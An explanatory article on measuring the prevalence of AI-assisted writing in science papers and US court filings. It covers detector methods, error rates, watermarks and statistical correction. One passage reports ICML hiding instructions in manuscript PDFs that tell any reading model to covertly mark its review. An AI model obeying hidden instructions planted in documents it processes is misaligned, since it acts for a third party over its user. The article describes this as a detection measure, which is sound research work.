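# How Much Scientific and Legal Writing Is AI-Assisted, and How to Measure It

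## What counts as AI-assisted writing, and which documents are counted

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have been able to use a language model to help write scientific papers and court documents, and researchers have tried to estimate how many do. Most scientific papers are now written with such help, at least in the fields that have been measured closely. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, put the share of astronomy papers at over half for 2025. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, put the share of biomedical papers at 89% by December 2025. For the US federal courts, Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, used a detection program on a sample of complaints, the documents that open civil lawsuits,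 and it flagged about a fifth of those from early 2026. Nobody has a good figure for briefs, the written arguments that a party files to persuade a court.

The counts of papers include authors who asked ChatGPT to smooth a few sentences, while the count of complaints probably misses most people who did only that. The numbers therefore don't show that scientists use AI several times as heavily as litigants. Much of the disagreement between published estimates comes from differences in what researchers chose to count.

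### Language models and the traces they leave

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing by having it predict each word from the words before it and adjusting its internal settings when the prediction is poor. To write, the program computes how likely each possible next word is, adds one of the likelier ones to the text, and repeats. Developers train chatbots further on sample answers and on people's ratings of answers, which is why chatbots follow requests such as "make this paragraph clearer".

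A single paragraph written by a language model can easily pass for a person's, but traces of AI use show up across many documents. Human authors each overuse different words, whereas a handful of models now writes for millions of people, so the words one model overuses turn up in thousands of papers in the same year. James Zou's group at Stanford University identified some of these words by experiment, as Stanford HAI's *How Much Research Is Being Written by Large Language Models?* (2024) describes. The group had models review scientific papers, compared the results with human reviews of the same papers, and listed the words that the models used more often, among them "commendable", "meticulous", "intricate" and "realm". In real reviews, the same words had jumped in frequency just as ChatGPT came out. Such marker words, which language models use more often than human authors did before 2023,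 can't prove that any one paper was written with AI, but a sudden surplus of ten thousand papers containing "intricate" is much harder to explain without it.

Vocabulary is only one kind of trace. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, computed 14 measures of style for some 45,000 human and model-written texts. In the wholly generated texts, the variety of the vocabulary averaged two standard deviations above the human level. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a text spreads its use over the words it contains, averaged one standard deviation above it. A simple classifier using only the 14 measures separated generated from human text more than 90% of the time for seven of the eight models, and about 79% of the time for the eighth. The researchers then had models edit human texts, producing 273,420 edited versions. Editing made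 the vocabulary only slightly more varied and lowered entropy, so it did not simply produce a weaker version of the pattern found in generated text. The measures were also much worse at distinguishing edited texts from texts that no model had touched. This makes AI assistance hard to count with these measures, since most of it is probably editing.

### How the documents come into being

Scientists usually write a manuscript over months, passing drafts among the co-authors. They may post it on a public server as a preprint before any journal has reviewed it. The version they send to a journal is called a submission. An editor can reject it without outside review (a desk rejection). Otherwise, outside specialists review it, the authors revise it, and a copy editor may go over the accepted text. People can use a language model at any of these steps, and a researcher who downloads the final version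 sees only the combined result. The text can also be newer than the date assigned to the paper. Saad and Ting date each astronomy paper by its first posting but read its latest revision, so a paper dated 2019 may contain sentences written in 2024.

A federal civil case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, which must state why the court has jurisdiction, the legal theory behind the claim and the facts that support it. Most plaintiffs have a lawyer draft the complaint. Those who represent themselves ("pro se") write their own or fill in a form from the court. Both sides then file motions, which ask the judge for a particular ruling, and briefs, which use statutes and earlier decisions to argue for or against that ruling. These documents enter the court record as filed, without going through a reviewer or copy editor, and the court keeps them however far the case proceeds.

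### The scale of assistance

Help from a model ranges from correcting a comma to writing the whole document. Two organisations have tried to divide this range for practical purposes. The STM Association, the publishers' trade body, set out nine classes of AI use in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025). Three of the nine concern the prose itself: refining the language, translating and drafting. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest AI conferences, has a track for position papers, which argue for a view. It required these papers to be substantially human-written, and its chairs listed the uses they considered violations. The table compares both approaches with five degrees of help.

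| Degree of help | What the model does | Publishers' class | Conference's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction | Fixes spelling, punctuation and grammar in the author's text | Language refinement | Clearly permissible |
| Translation | Renders the author's text in another language | Translation | Borderline |
| Rephrasing | Rewords and rearranges the author's draft, keeping its claims | Refinement, or drafting if the rewriting is significant | Borderline |
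| Drafting from notes | Turns a plan or notes into paragraphs | Drafting | Clearly impermissible when the plan is one sentence |
| Full generation | Writes the text from a topic or an instruction | Drafting | Clearly impermissible |

The two schemes agree at both ends of the scale but are vague about the middle, where much actual use must lie. Publishers' disclosure rules add another dividing line near the bottom of the scale. The STM Association says authors need not disclose language refinement, and Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, calls the exemption for copyediting the most widely accepted position. Yet authors who declare AI use mostly declare this kind of editing. Saad and Ting read 513 statements of use in astronomy papers, and almost all gave grammar, clarity or language editing as the purpose.

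Some writers define AI assistance by intellectual ownership. In *Project Rachel* (2025), writing is "AI-assisted" when people use tools to refine or expand their own ideas and prose and keep intellectual ownership, and "AI-generated" when a system produces the substance with minimal human intervention. This distinction is reasonable as ethics but does not work for counting, because the text does not show who owns the ideas. One author can own every idea in prose that a model wrote from four pages of careful notes, while another can reword an argument that a model invented. The NeurIPS chairs conceded that they often could not tell authors who used AI extensively but responsibly from authors who broke the rule. Word counts have the same limitation. Gray points out that generating a whole paper with AI and using it to adjust a paper's style both leave marker words, and his method cannot separate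 the two.

The most workable definition is broad: a document is AI-assisted if a language model wrote, edited, rephrased or translated any part of it. Prevalence is then the true share of such documents in a defined population. Because the definition is so broad, readers learn very little about a particular document from knowing that it is AI-assisted. For *More Versus Better*, an editorial in the management journal *Organization Science*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) scored the journal's submissions with a detector, a program that judges whether a model produced a given document or passage. They treated scores below 15% as little or no AI writing, 15–30% as collaborative, 30–70% as giving the model substantial control and anything higher as primarily AI-generated, and they call these cut-offs judgement calls. Their own editorial, which an AI tool had lightly copyedited, scored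 8.8%, so it is AI-assisted under the broad definition but falls in the lowest band of their scale.

Detectors in general seem to respond to heavy AI use rather than light editing. The NeurIPS chairs took ten passages from papers published before ChatGPT and had a model alter them in a dozen ways. The detector Pangram, which Shah and Levy and the *Organization Science* editors also used, flagged none of the permissible edits and no passage in which the model had written 20% or less. Ten passages is a small test, but if the result holds more widely, using a detector to count AI-assisted complaints misses much of the light editing that counting marker words in papers picks up.

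*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measures the overall magnitude of AI editing, S, as the product of its scope, Q, and its intensity, M. Scope is the proportion of words that the model affected, and intensity is the average size of the change among those words. A model that changes 80% of an author's words at an intensity of 0.1 and one that changes 10% of them at an intensity of 0.8 both give S = 0.08, though the first has polished most of a paper and the second has more or less replaced a paragraph or two. When the researchers ran their program on texts that models had been asked to polish to different degrees, scope rose steadily with the degree requested and intensity stayed fairly level.

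### Documents, sections and sentences

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions in a year, each 200 sentences long. A model edited some part of 700 of them. Of those 700, 250 contain at least one paragraph that a model drafted, including 40 that a model wrote entirely. Those 40 contain 8,000 model-written sentences, and the other 210 contain 16,000, or about 76 each. Together, these sentences make up 12% of the 200,000 submitted. A journalist could accurately report that AI was used on 70% of submissions, that 25% contain AI-written passages, that AI wrote 4% of them entirely, or that AI wrote 12% of the text. A careless headline writer could turn any of these figures into "AI writes X% of papers".

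The 12% figure also assumes that all sentences count as the authors' own in the 450 manuscripts that a model edited without drafting anything. Suppose the model reworded a quarter of those sentences. Counting the reworded sentences as the model's would add 22,500 to its total and raise the share to 23%, without any change to the manuscripts.

A similar confusion affected one of the first widely reported estimates. In May 2024 Stanford HAI wrote that 17.5% of computer science papers had at least some content drafted by AI. But the figure measured the fraction of sentences in abstracts that a model had substantially modified, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The share of papers with at least one such sentence could have been much higher. The companion figure of 16.9% for peer reviews was also a share of sentences, from a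 single conference, according to *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026). A sentence share also doesn't show what the model did. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) estimates a sentence share for each paper, but warns that it cannot determine the mode or degree of AI use in an individual case.

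Studies can also count sections or passages, and the share that appears AI-assisted depends heavily on their length. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of a model in 89% of whole biomedical papers in December 2025. In Methods sections, the figure was 54% for whole sections but 32% for random passages of 255 words, about the length of an abstract. For passages of the same length from Discussion sections, it was 68%. Authors have more opportunities to use a model in a longer text, and any model-written text is more likely to include a telltale word when there is more of it.

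The share of assisted passages can't be converted into the share of assisted papers, or any other unit, without knowing how the assistance is distributed. If every paper has ten passages and 10% of all passages are assisted, the share of papers with at least one assisted passage can range from 10% to 100%. It is 10% if a few papers are assisted throughout and the rest not at all, and 100% if every paper has exactly one assisted passage. If the assisted passages are distributed at random, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

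When a detector is used, the count also depends on how it divides the text and what score qualifies. Pangram cuts a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words, labels each one, and scores the document by the percentage of windows flagged. Of the roughly 970 position papers submitted to NeurIPS, 70.5% scored at least 50%, 42.7% scored at least 90%, and 28.2% scored 100%. When the chairs repeated the scan with windows of about 100 words, the share scoring 100% fell to 2.16%. Neither 28.2% nor 2.16% is the share of papers written entirely by a model. The larger windows can hide human sentences inside a flagged block, and the smaller ones miss too much AI text. None of the ten papers that the chairs had ChatGPT generate scored 100% with the smaller windows. Shah and Levy counted a complaint if Pangram gave any positive probability that a model had generated its contents, so their figure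 of one fifth of complaints can't be compared with the conference's 28.2%, even though both come from Pangram.

### Submissions, preprints and published papers

A count also needs a population, and most studies of scientific writing have used public papers. Gartenberg and colleagues object that these studies mix what authors wrote with what editors selected and what changed in revision. They instead examined the 6,957 first submissions their journal had received since January 2021, and found that selection there was strong. Carrigan, in *Using LLMs to help you write papers*, quotes their finding that manuscripts scoring above 30% for AI writing had desk rejection rates nearly 30 percentage points higher than the rest. Only 3.2% of those above 70% won an invitation to revise, compared with more than three times that rate among submissions with little AI writing. Manuscripts in the 15–30% band,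 however, did slightly better than average. These results come from one journal in one field, but *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that reviewers for ICLR, another large AI conference, also gave lower scores to papers with more AI text.

Suppose the invented journal accepts 10% of the 300 manuscripts that no model touched, 12% of the 450 that a model only edited, and 4% of the 250 with model-drafted passages. It then publishes 30, 54 and 10 papers from these groups. The share with drafted passages falls from 25% of submissions to 11% of published papers, while the share with editing alone rises from 45% to 57%. The share with any assistance falls from 70% to 68%, but if six of the 30 untouched papers are then polished with a model during revision, it rises to 74%. The published share can therefore be higher or lower than the submitted share, and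 the direction may differ for light and heavy use.

Preprints are also written closer to their release than published papers. Gray estimates that authors wrote a typical preprint a few weeks before it appeared, and a typical published paper six to twelve months before. As long as AI use is growing, preprints will show more of it than journal papers, even if the same people write both. Preprints also come disproportionately from certain fields, including computer science and physics, so a difference between preprints and journals may partly be a difference between disciplines.

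### Complaints, motions, briefs and the people who file them

For court filings, the main divisions are by type of document and who wrote it. A complaint describes events and makes legal claims based on them, and a layperson with a chatbot can produce a passable one. A brief depends on finding and reading precedents. We have no reason to expect lawyers and self-represented parties to use models equally often for either type, so a figure for complaints cannot be used as an estimate for briefs.

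The size of the self-represented group also depends on which cases are counted. Shah and Levy put it at 16.8% of federal civil cases in fiscal year 2025, up from a long-run average of 11%. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* puts it at about a third of some 300,000 new lawsuits and 42,000 appeals a year. Shah and Levy leave out organised mass litigation and suits by prisoners, who mostly have no lawyer, and these exclusions probably explain much of the gap. *The New Pro Se* (2026) is narrower still, counting only self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and certain statutory cases who did not use a court's form. Its estimate of 13.9% covers the whole period since generative AI became widespread, including the early months, so it does not contradict the higher figure for all complaints in 2026. All these figures are for federal courts, but state and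 local courts handle more than 90% of civil litigation in the United States.

### Who holds the texts

Publishers keep submissions confidential and rejected ones normally never become public, so outsiders cannot measure AI use in them. Most of the evidence comes from editors who scanned their own files, as at *Organization Science* and NeurIPS. ICLR is a rare exception because it posts its submissions and reviews online. Emi, who works for the company behind Pangram, scanned all 19,000 or so papers for the 2026 conference and found that 61% were mostly human-written and 9% were more than half AI-written. The organisers had already rejected and removed some fully generated papers, so the scan did not cover every submission.

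Court filings, by contrast, are public in principle but expensive to collect in bulk. Federal courts release them through an online system, PACER, which charges 10 cents a page up to $3.00 a document and waives the bill for users who owe $30 or less in a quarter, according to U.S. Courts. A notice in U.S. Courts' *PACER* (2026) says the price will rise to 12 cents a page and the waiver to $40 on January 1, 2027. These fees are low for someone following one case, but a researcher who wanted 10,000 briefs of 25 pages each would pay $25,000 at the current price and $30,000 at the new one, plus the cost of searching the dockets to find them. Shah and Levy instead used RECAP, a free archive of documents that PACER users have uploaded, and accepted that it over-represents cases with lawyers.

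## Classifying documents one at a time and correcting the count

The most direct way to count AI-assisted documents is to run a detector on each one and count the flags. The flagged share rarely equals the true share, because a detector flags some documents that people wrote unaided and misses some that a model helped to write. Researchers who know both error rates can correct for them with simple arithmetic, but the rates are hard to determine because they depend on the kind of document, the model that people used and how much of the writing it did.

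### How detectors work

The oldest method measures how predictable a text is. A language model goes through the text and computes, at each point, how likely the actual next word was. If the n words of a text had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n]

A text in which every word has a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Chatbots mostly produce likely words, so their text tends to have a lower perplexity than a person's. But people write predictable text too, such as standard contract clauses, and a chatbot can produce unpredictable text when it answers an odd request.

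DetectGPT (2023) avoids this problem by comparing a text with slightly altered copies. A second program rewords a few phrases at a time, and the detector checks whether the copies are more or less probable than the original. Changes to a model's own text usually make it less probable, while changes to a person's text can make it more or less probable. Binoculars (2024) uses two related models. It divides the text's perplexity under one model by a "cross-perplexity", which measures how improbable the other model's predictions are under the first. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so the ratio stays comparable across subjects. A low ratio suggests that a model wrote the text.

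Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker successor to DetectGPT, need no training on labelled examples, which once made them attractive, but both do badly on text from recent models. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, set each detector's threshold so that it flagged no human-written review in a calibration set. Binoculars then caught about 22% of the reviews written entirely by newer models, and Fast-DetectGPT caught about 70%. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, tested both on text extracted from maths-heavy papers, and each caught less than 1% of the passages that leading models had written.

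Most current counts use classifiers trained on examples. The developer collects texts that people wrote before ChatGPT and has models write a counterpart to each, similar in subject and length, then trains a neural network to tell the two sets apart. Next, the developer looks for human texts that the network still flags as AI-written, adds more like them to the training set, and retrains the network. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes Pangram as a classifier of this type. According to Saha and colleagues, Pangram's developers also trained version 3.0 using the distance between an edited text and its human original, so that the program could estimate how heavily a model had edited a text.

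GPTZero, another commercial detector, is harder to describe because its code is secret and outsiders disagree about how it works. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* says it runs a classifier on each sentence, while Epoch AI, a research group, says it relies on perplexity and on how much the perplexity varies across a text. Researchers can't inspect either product, so they have to measure its errors from outside.

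Stylometric detectors, such as Shan and colleagues' classifier, combine measures of style into a score. Such a detector can be right 90% of the time and still flag one human text in ten. When Huang and colleagues set the threshold for a similar score to allow one false flag per thousand human passages, it caught 0.6% of the leading models' prose and none of their proofs. General-purpose chatbots now detect AI text much better. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), they wrongly flagged few human documents, and more capable models were more accurate.

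A watermark differs from all of these because the model's developer builds it into the writing. In one common design, the program uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary in half before each word, then favours one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. A 200-word passage without a watermark would contain about 100 of them by chance, with a standard deviation of 7, so 140 would be very strong evidence of a watermark.

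Saha and colleagues describe a variant of watermarking that ICML, a large machine-learning conference, adopted in 2026. The organisers hid instructions in the manuscript PDFs telling any model that read them to put a covert mark in its review. They could do this because they controlled the file that a reviewer would upload to a chatbot, whereas nobody controls what scientists and litigants upload. A count of watermarked papers would cover only models whose developers add a mark and let researchers test for it. To turn that count into a prevalence, researchers would also need to know what share of all assisted writing comes from those models, which is about as hard to measure as the prevalence itself.

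### Tests on generated text

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is the best-known independent test of commercial detectors. Jabarian and Imas took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, had four AI models write a counterpart to each, and ran Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and an older open-source classifier on all the passages. Each detector gives a passage a score, and a stricter threshold for flagging it as AI-written means fewer false positives but more misses. To compare the detectors fairly, they capped the false-positive rate and recorded what each detector then missed.

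| Detector | Missed with false positives capped at 0.5% | Missed with a cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| Open-source classifier | over 99% | over 99% |

The ranges cover the four models. GPTZero's 100% overstates how badly it performed. Its false-positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold Jabarian and Imas tried between 0.1 and 0.9, so it could only get below 0.5% by flagging nothing. Pangram's result is impressive, but the passages were news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, with no scientific or legal text, and a model had written every AI passage from start to finish. Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds on the same passages they used to test the detectors, which makes every detector look slightly better than it is.

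AI-written text is harder to detect in science than in fiction when the model imitates a particular author. Epoch AI tested three detectors, in the versions available in June 2026, on 500-word passages. The detectors almost always caught text that three leading models wrote from a one-line request. Epoch AI then showed each model five passages by a particular author and asked for something new in the same style. The detectors missed 1–5% of the imitations in fiction, but in scientific writing Pangram missed 25%, GPTZero 24% and OriginalityAI 29%. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini. Scientists who paste in a draft or an old paper as a guide may also make the model's text harder to detect, even if they aren't trying to hide anything.

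Which model produced the text matters even more. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions reduce old abstracts from the journal *PNAS* to key points and expand these into new abstracts. Pangram 3.3.2 wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest of the 23. Newer models were not consistently harder to detect, so release dates would not have predicted this gap. The miss rate also varied by field, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. If Pangram flagged 20% of abstracts in each of these fields, and all the assistance were of this kind, the true share of AI-assisted abstracts would be about 27% in the social sciences and 36% in the health sciences.

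AI-written mathematics is even harder to detect. Huang and colleagues removed single passages from papers posted before ChatGPT and had models fill the gaps after reading the rest of the paper. Using text extracted from PDFs, Pangram 4 detected 69% of the leading models' prose and 32% of their proofs. Much of the reason for these misses was a cautious threshold. When the researchers loosened it until about one human passage in a thousand was flagged, Pangram detected 87% of the prose and 66% of the proofs. At the same false-positive rate, their own detector, SnapJudge, detected 92–93% of both. SnapJudge takes an image of the page as input, which keeps the formatting of formulas that text extraction destroys.

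There is less evidence of Pangram's accuracy on legal documents. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy, who used Pangram on complaints, relied for its accuracy on Jabarian and Imas's benchmark, which contains no legal text. The objection is fair. Atkinson and O'Bryan's *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), which Pangram partly funded, comes closest to answering it. They ran Pangram on government documents from ten American and Chinese sources, including the *Federal Register*, in which US agencies publish their rules and notices. It flagged almost nothing from 2021 in any of them. This suggests that Pangram produces few false positives on official prose, but it doesn't show how many AI-assisted documents Pangram misses.

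### Edited and mixed text

Most AI assistance is probably editing, so a detector's sensitivity to edited text matters more for a count than its sensitivity to generated text. Saha and colleagues took 3,499 peer reviews written in 2017 or earlier and produced versions with different degrees of AI help. For the lightly edited versions, they told a model to polish a review's grammar, flow and clarity while keeping its content. Pangram labelled 3.1% of these polished reviews "AI", 22.2% "Mixed" and 74.7% "Human". GPTZero labelled 3.4% "AI", 86.1% "Mixed" and 10.5% "Human". The two detectors therefore give nearly identical counts if only "AI" labels are included, but if "Mixed" labels are included too, GPTZero catches about 90% of the polished reviews and Pangram about 25%.

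Under the broad definition of AI assistance, "Mixed" labels should count as flags. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays from before ChatGPT and found that counting these labels increased false positives, slightly for GPTZero and much more for Pangram. Researchers therefore have to measure the false-positive rate under the same rule they use for the count.

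Heavier editing is much easier to detect. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve 642 published abstracts and make them sound more human, with at least some changes. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither flagged any of the original 2013–15 abstracts. Across these results and the NeurIPS chairs' small test, in which Pangram flagged none of the permissible edits, Pangram's sensitivity to "editing" ranged from zero to 80%, depending on what the model was told to do. Further rewriting, by hand or with software, generally lowers sensitivity.

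When AI writes most of a text, the labels can instead overstate its role. When Saha and colleagues gave a model the main points of a human review and had it write the rest, Pangram labelled 93% of the results "AI". They argue that Pangram's maker therefore probably overstated the share of ICLR reviews that were fully AI-generated when it reported 21%, since some of those reviews must contain a person's judgements. This error doesn't affect a count of AI-assisted reviews, which includes both fully AI-generated reviews and those that AI wrote from a person's points.

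Huang and colleagues tried to separate AI-polished from AI-generated text by training a second set of detectors with three classes: human, polished and generated. In their own tests, these detectors rarely confused polished with generated text. On real papers from the preprint server arXiv, they classified at most 1.1% of text windows in any month as polished and up to 31.1% as generated. The researchers conclude that people now commonly use AI for more than polishing. That may be right, but in the earlier tests, the version that reads extracted text had misclassified 34.5% of the polished prose and 67.4% of the polished proofs as human. The detectors could easily miss edits lighter than those tested, and the flagged windows would then be the heavily assisted ones.

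### People writing in a second language

In 2023, Stanford University researchers found that detectors disproportionately flagged non-native speakers' English as AI-generated, and Georgetown Law cites this as an argument against using detectors on legal complaints. Tests based on predictability are prone to this error because people writing in a second language often use common words and constructions, so their text, like a chatbot's, tends to have low perplexity.

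It is less clear whether current classifiers have the same fault. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that Pangram 3.3, released in May 2026, has a lower false-positive rate on non-native English than earlier versions. It gives an overall rate of 0.04% but none for non-native writers, and the rate for a small group could be much higher than the average. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero scores rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary, which is almost the opposite of the simple style that misled older detectors. But they pooled human and rewritten abstracts and did not test multilingual writers, so their result doesn't show whether the fault persists.

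Bias of this kind can distort comparisons between countries. Suppose 10% of papers are AI-assisted in each of two countries and a detector catches 90% of them. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of unaided papers in one country and 4% in the other, the flagged shares will be 9.5% and 12.6%. A researcher who assumed a false positive rate of 0.5% for both would correctly estimate a prevalence of 10% in the first country but wrongly estimate 13.5% in the second.

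Researchers can easily measure a classifier's false-positive rate for each group of scientific authors, because every large country has plenty of papers from before November 2022. The same check is much harder for legal complaints, because court records rarely show a person's first language. Second-language writers have more reason to use a model for translation and polishing, so a higher flagged share among them after 2022 doesn't prove that the classifier is biased.

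### Correcting the flagged share

Let π be the prevalence, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The flags come from two groups. A share π of the documents is AI-assisted, and the detector flags a fraction s of them. The remaining 1 − π are unaided, and the detector flags a fraction f of those. The flagged share p is therefore

p = πs + (1 − π)f

Subtracting f from both sides gives p − f = π(s − f), and so

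π = (p − f) / (s − f)

or, in words, prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate). Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction of 1978, when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a detector flags 18% of a set of documents and has a false-positive rate of 0.5%. If its sensitivity is 95%, the prevalence is 0.175 / 0.945, or about 18.5%, which is close to the raw figure. If its sensitivity is 60%, the prevalence is 0.175 / 0.595, or about 29%. If the detector instead flags only 3% of documents and has a false-positive rate of 2%, the prevalence is between 1% and 2% at either sensitivity, and about two thirds of the flags are false.

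| Flagged | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Prevalence | False flags as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.5% | 95% | 18.5% | 2% |
| 18% | 0.5% | 60% | 29.4% | 2% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 95% | 2.6% | 16% |
| 3% | 2% | 95% | 1.1% | 66% |
| 3% | 2% | 60% | 1.7% | 66% |

The corrected count depends mainly on the classifier's false-positive rate when few documents are AI-assisted, and on its sensitivity when many are. Studies of documents from 2023, when AI use was still rare, therefore needed a very accurate estimate of the false-positive rate. Studies of documents from 2026 need an accurate estimate of sensitivity, which is harder to get.

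Some studies avoid the problem by assuming that the detector misses nothing. For arXiv papers, *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) takes the false-positive rate from 2020–2022 papers and sets sensitivity to 100%, which reduces the formula to (p − f) / (1 − f). In the first example, this gives 17.6%. Because sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, the result is a lower bound on prevalence rather than an estimate of it, provided the false-positive rate is right.

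Researchers can't simply put a published sensitivity into the formula, because sensitivity depends on how people use models as well as on the detector. When both "AI" and "Mixed" count as flags, Pangram catches about 25% of polished peer reviews and about 98% of generated ones. If every assisted review were generated, a flagged share of 18% would mean a prevalence of about 18%. If half were polished and half generated, the average sensitivity would be 62% and the prevalence 29%. If four fifths were polished, the sensitivity would be 40% and the prevalence 44%. The flagged share is the same in all three cases, so researchers can't use it to tell which case applies.

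Researchers could instead count only documents that a model drafted, since detectors catch those more reliably. The false-positive rate then becomes hard to estimate, because it includes flagged documents that a model only polished. Researchers cannot use documents from before ChatGPT to measure how often detectors flag polished documents, since no chatbot had polished any of them.

### Measuring the error rates

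To measure false positives, researchers run the detector on documents of the same kind as those they are studying, but from before November 2022, where almost any flag must be false. The kind of document matters because a detector's false positive rate can vary with it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set an open version of Pangram to flag 1% of the human text in benchmark collections. On web pages archived before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

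The flagged pages were not early AI texts. The commercial Pangram 4 checked a random 20,100 of the old pages and flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 flagged by the open version. The false flags clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. Complaints are also full of captions and stock phrases, so a rate measured on news articles or novels may not apply to them.

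Testing a detector on old documents can give misleading results for several reasons. The documents may have been revised later, so Huang and colleagues took their human passages only from papers that nobody had revised after 2021. Researchers also have to convert old and new documents to text in the same way. Huang and colleagues found that programs that read text off page images can insert symbols typical of AI writing into human text, which is a concern for court filings because many exist only as scans. The detector's developers may also have trained it on the same documents that a researcher uses to test it. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made Pangram's record on their human reviews look better than it is.

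The sample of old documents also has to be large. If a detector makes no mistakes on n human documents, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts, so their false-positive rates could still be as high as 1.5%. That matters little if a detector flags 18% of documents, but if it flags 3%, half of the flags could be false.

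A small sample is sometimes enough to show whether false positives could explain a difference between fields. Pangram flagged 26.6% of Karr and colleagues' theology abstracts from 2023–25 but only 2.1% of those in chemistry. Real differences in AI use look like a better explanation than false flags, although Karr and colleagues take the gap as a sign that detectors behave unevenly across fields. Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15, so its false-positive rate in theology is unlikely to exceed 4%. It caught 92% of the AI-improved abstracts in theology and 74% in chemistry, a difference too small to explain the gap. Correcting for these sensitivities and assuming no false positives gives a prevalence of about 29% in theology and 3% in chemistry. The samples are small, however, and the sensitivities apply to one model and one instruction.

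To measure sensitivity, researchers need documents they know are AI-assisted, but real papers and complaints seldom come with a reliable record of what a model did. Researchers therefore usually take old documents and have current models polish, rewrite and draft them. They should report sensitivity separately for each kind of help, so that readers can try different mixtures of help. They also have to exclude texts used to train the detector. When Visokay and colleagues did so, the open detector's sensitivity to generated English fell from about 90% to 73%. Keeping those texts would have lowered their prevalence estimate by about a fifth.

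Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Suppose the 18% comes from 1,000 documents and the 60% sensitivity from a test on 100 assisted ones. The standard error is 1.2 percentage points for the 18% and 4.9 points for the sensitivity. In the corrected prevalence, these produce errors of about 2.0 and 2.4 points, which combine to 3.2 points and give a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 36%. Most reports would give only the margin on the 18%, about 2.4 points either way. Doubling the number of scanned documents would reduce the error less than testing the detector on more assisted documents.

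Researchers can also get the interval by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a different classifier, which judges whether two reviewers made the same point. In each of 10,000 rounds, the program redraws the sample of papers, redraws both error rates from distributions that reflect their uncertainty, and applies the correction again. It redraws whole papers instead of single comparisons because comparisons from the same paper resemble each other. The same precaution makes sense when a sample includes several complaints by one person.

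Visokay and colleagues used one statistical model that combined two detectors, let the false-positive rate vary with a page's language, length and type, and accounted for disagreement between test collections. The open Pangram's sensitivity to English text, for example, ranged from 66% to 100% across those collections. The researchers estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with an interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. They assumed that the two detectors miss documents independently, but the misses overlapped somewhat in tests, which they say makes the estimate too low.

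All of this has to be repeated as models change. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors and set them to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. In 18 of 20 cases, a detector trained on a company's earlier models worked well on the next one, catching a median of 95% of its rewrites. In the other two, it caught 27% (GPT-5) and 4% (Muse-Glimmer). These two models also differed most in vocabulary from their closest predecessors, so comparing word frequencies may give an early warning that a detector needs retesting.

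Nakajima and Mizuno ran a separate detector for each of the 23 versions and counted an abstract as flagged if any detector flagged it. This caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 12% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged under 1% of the human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

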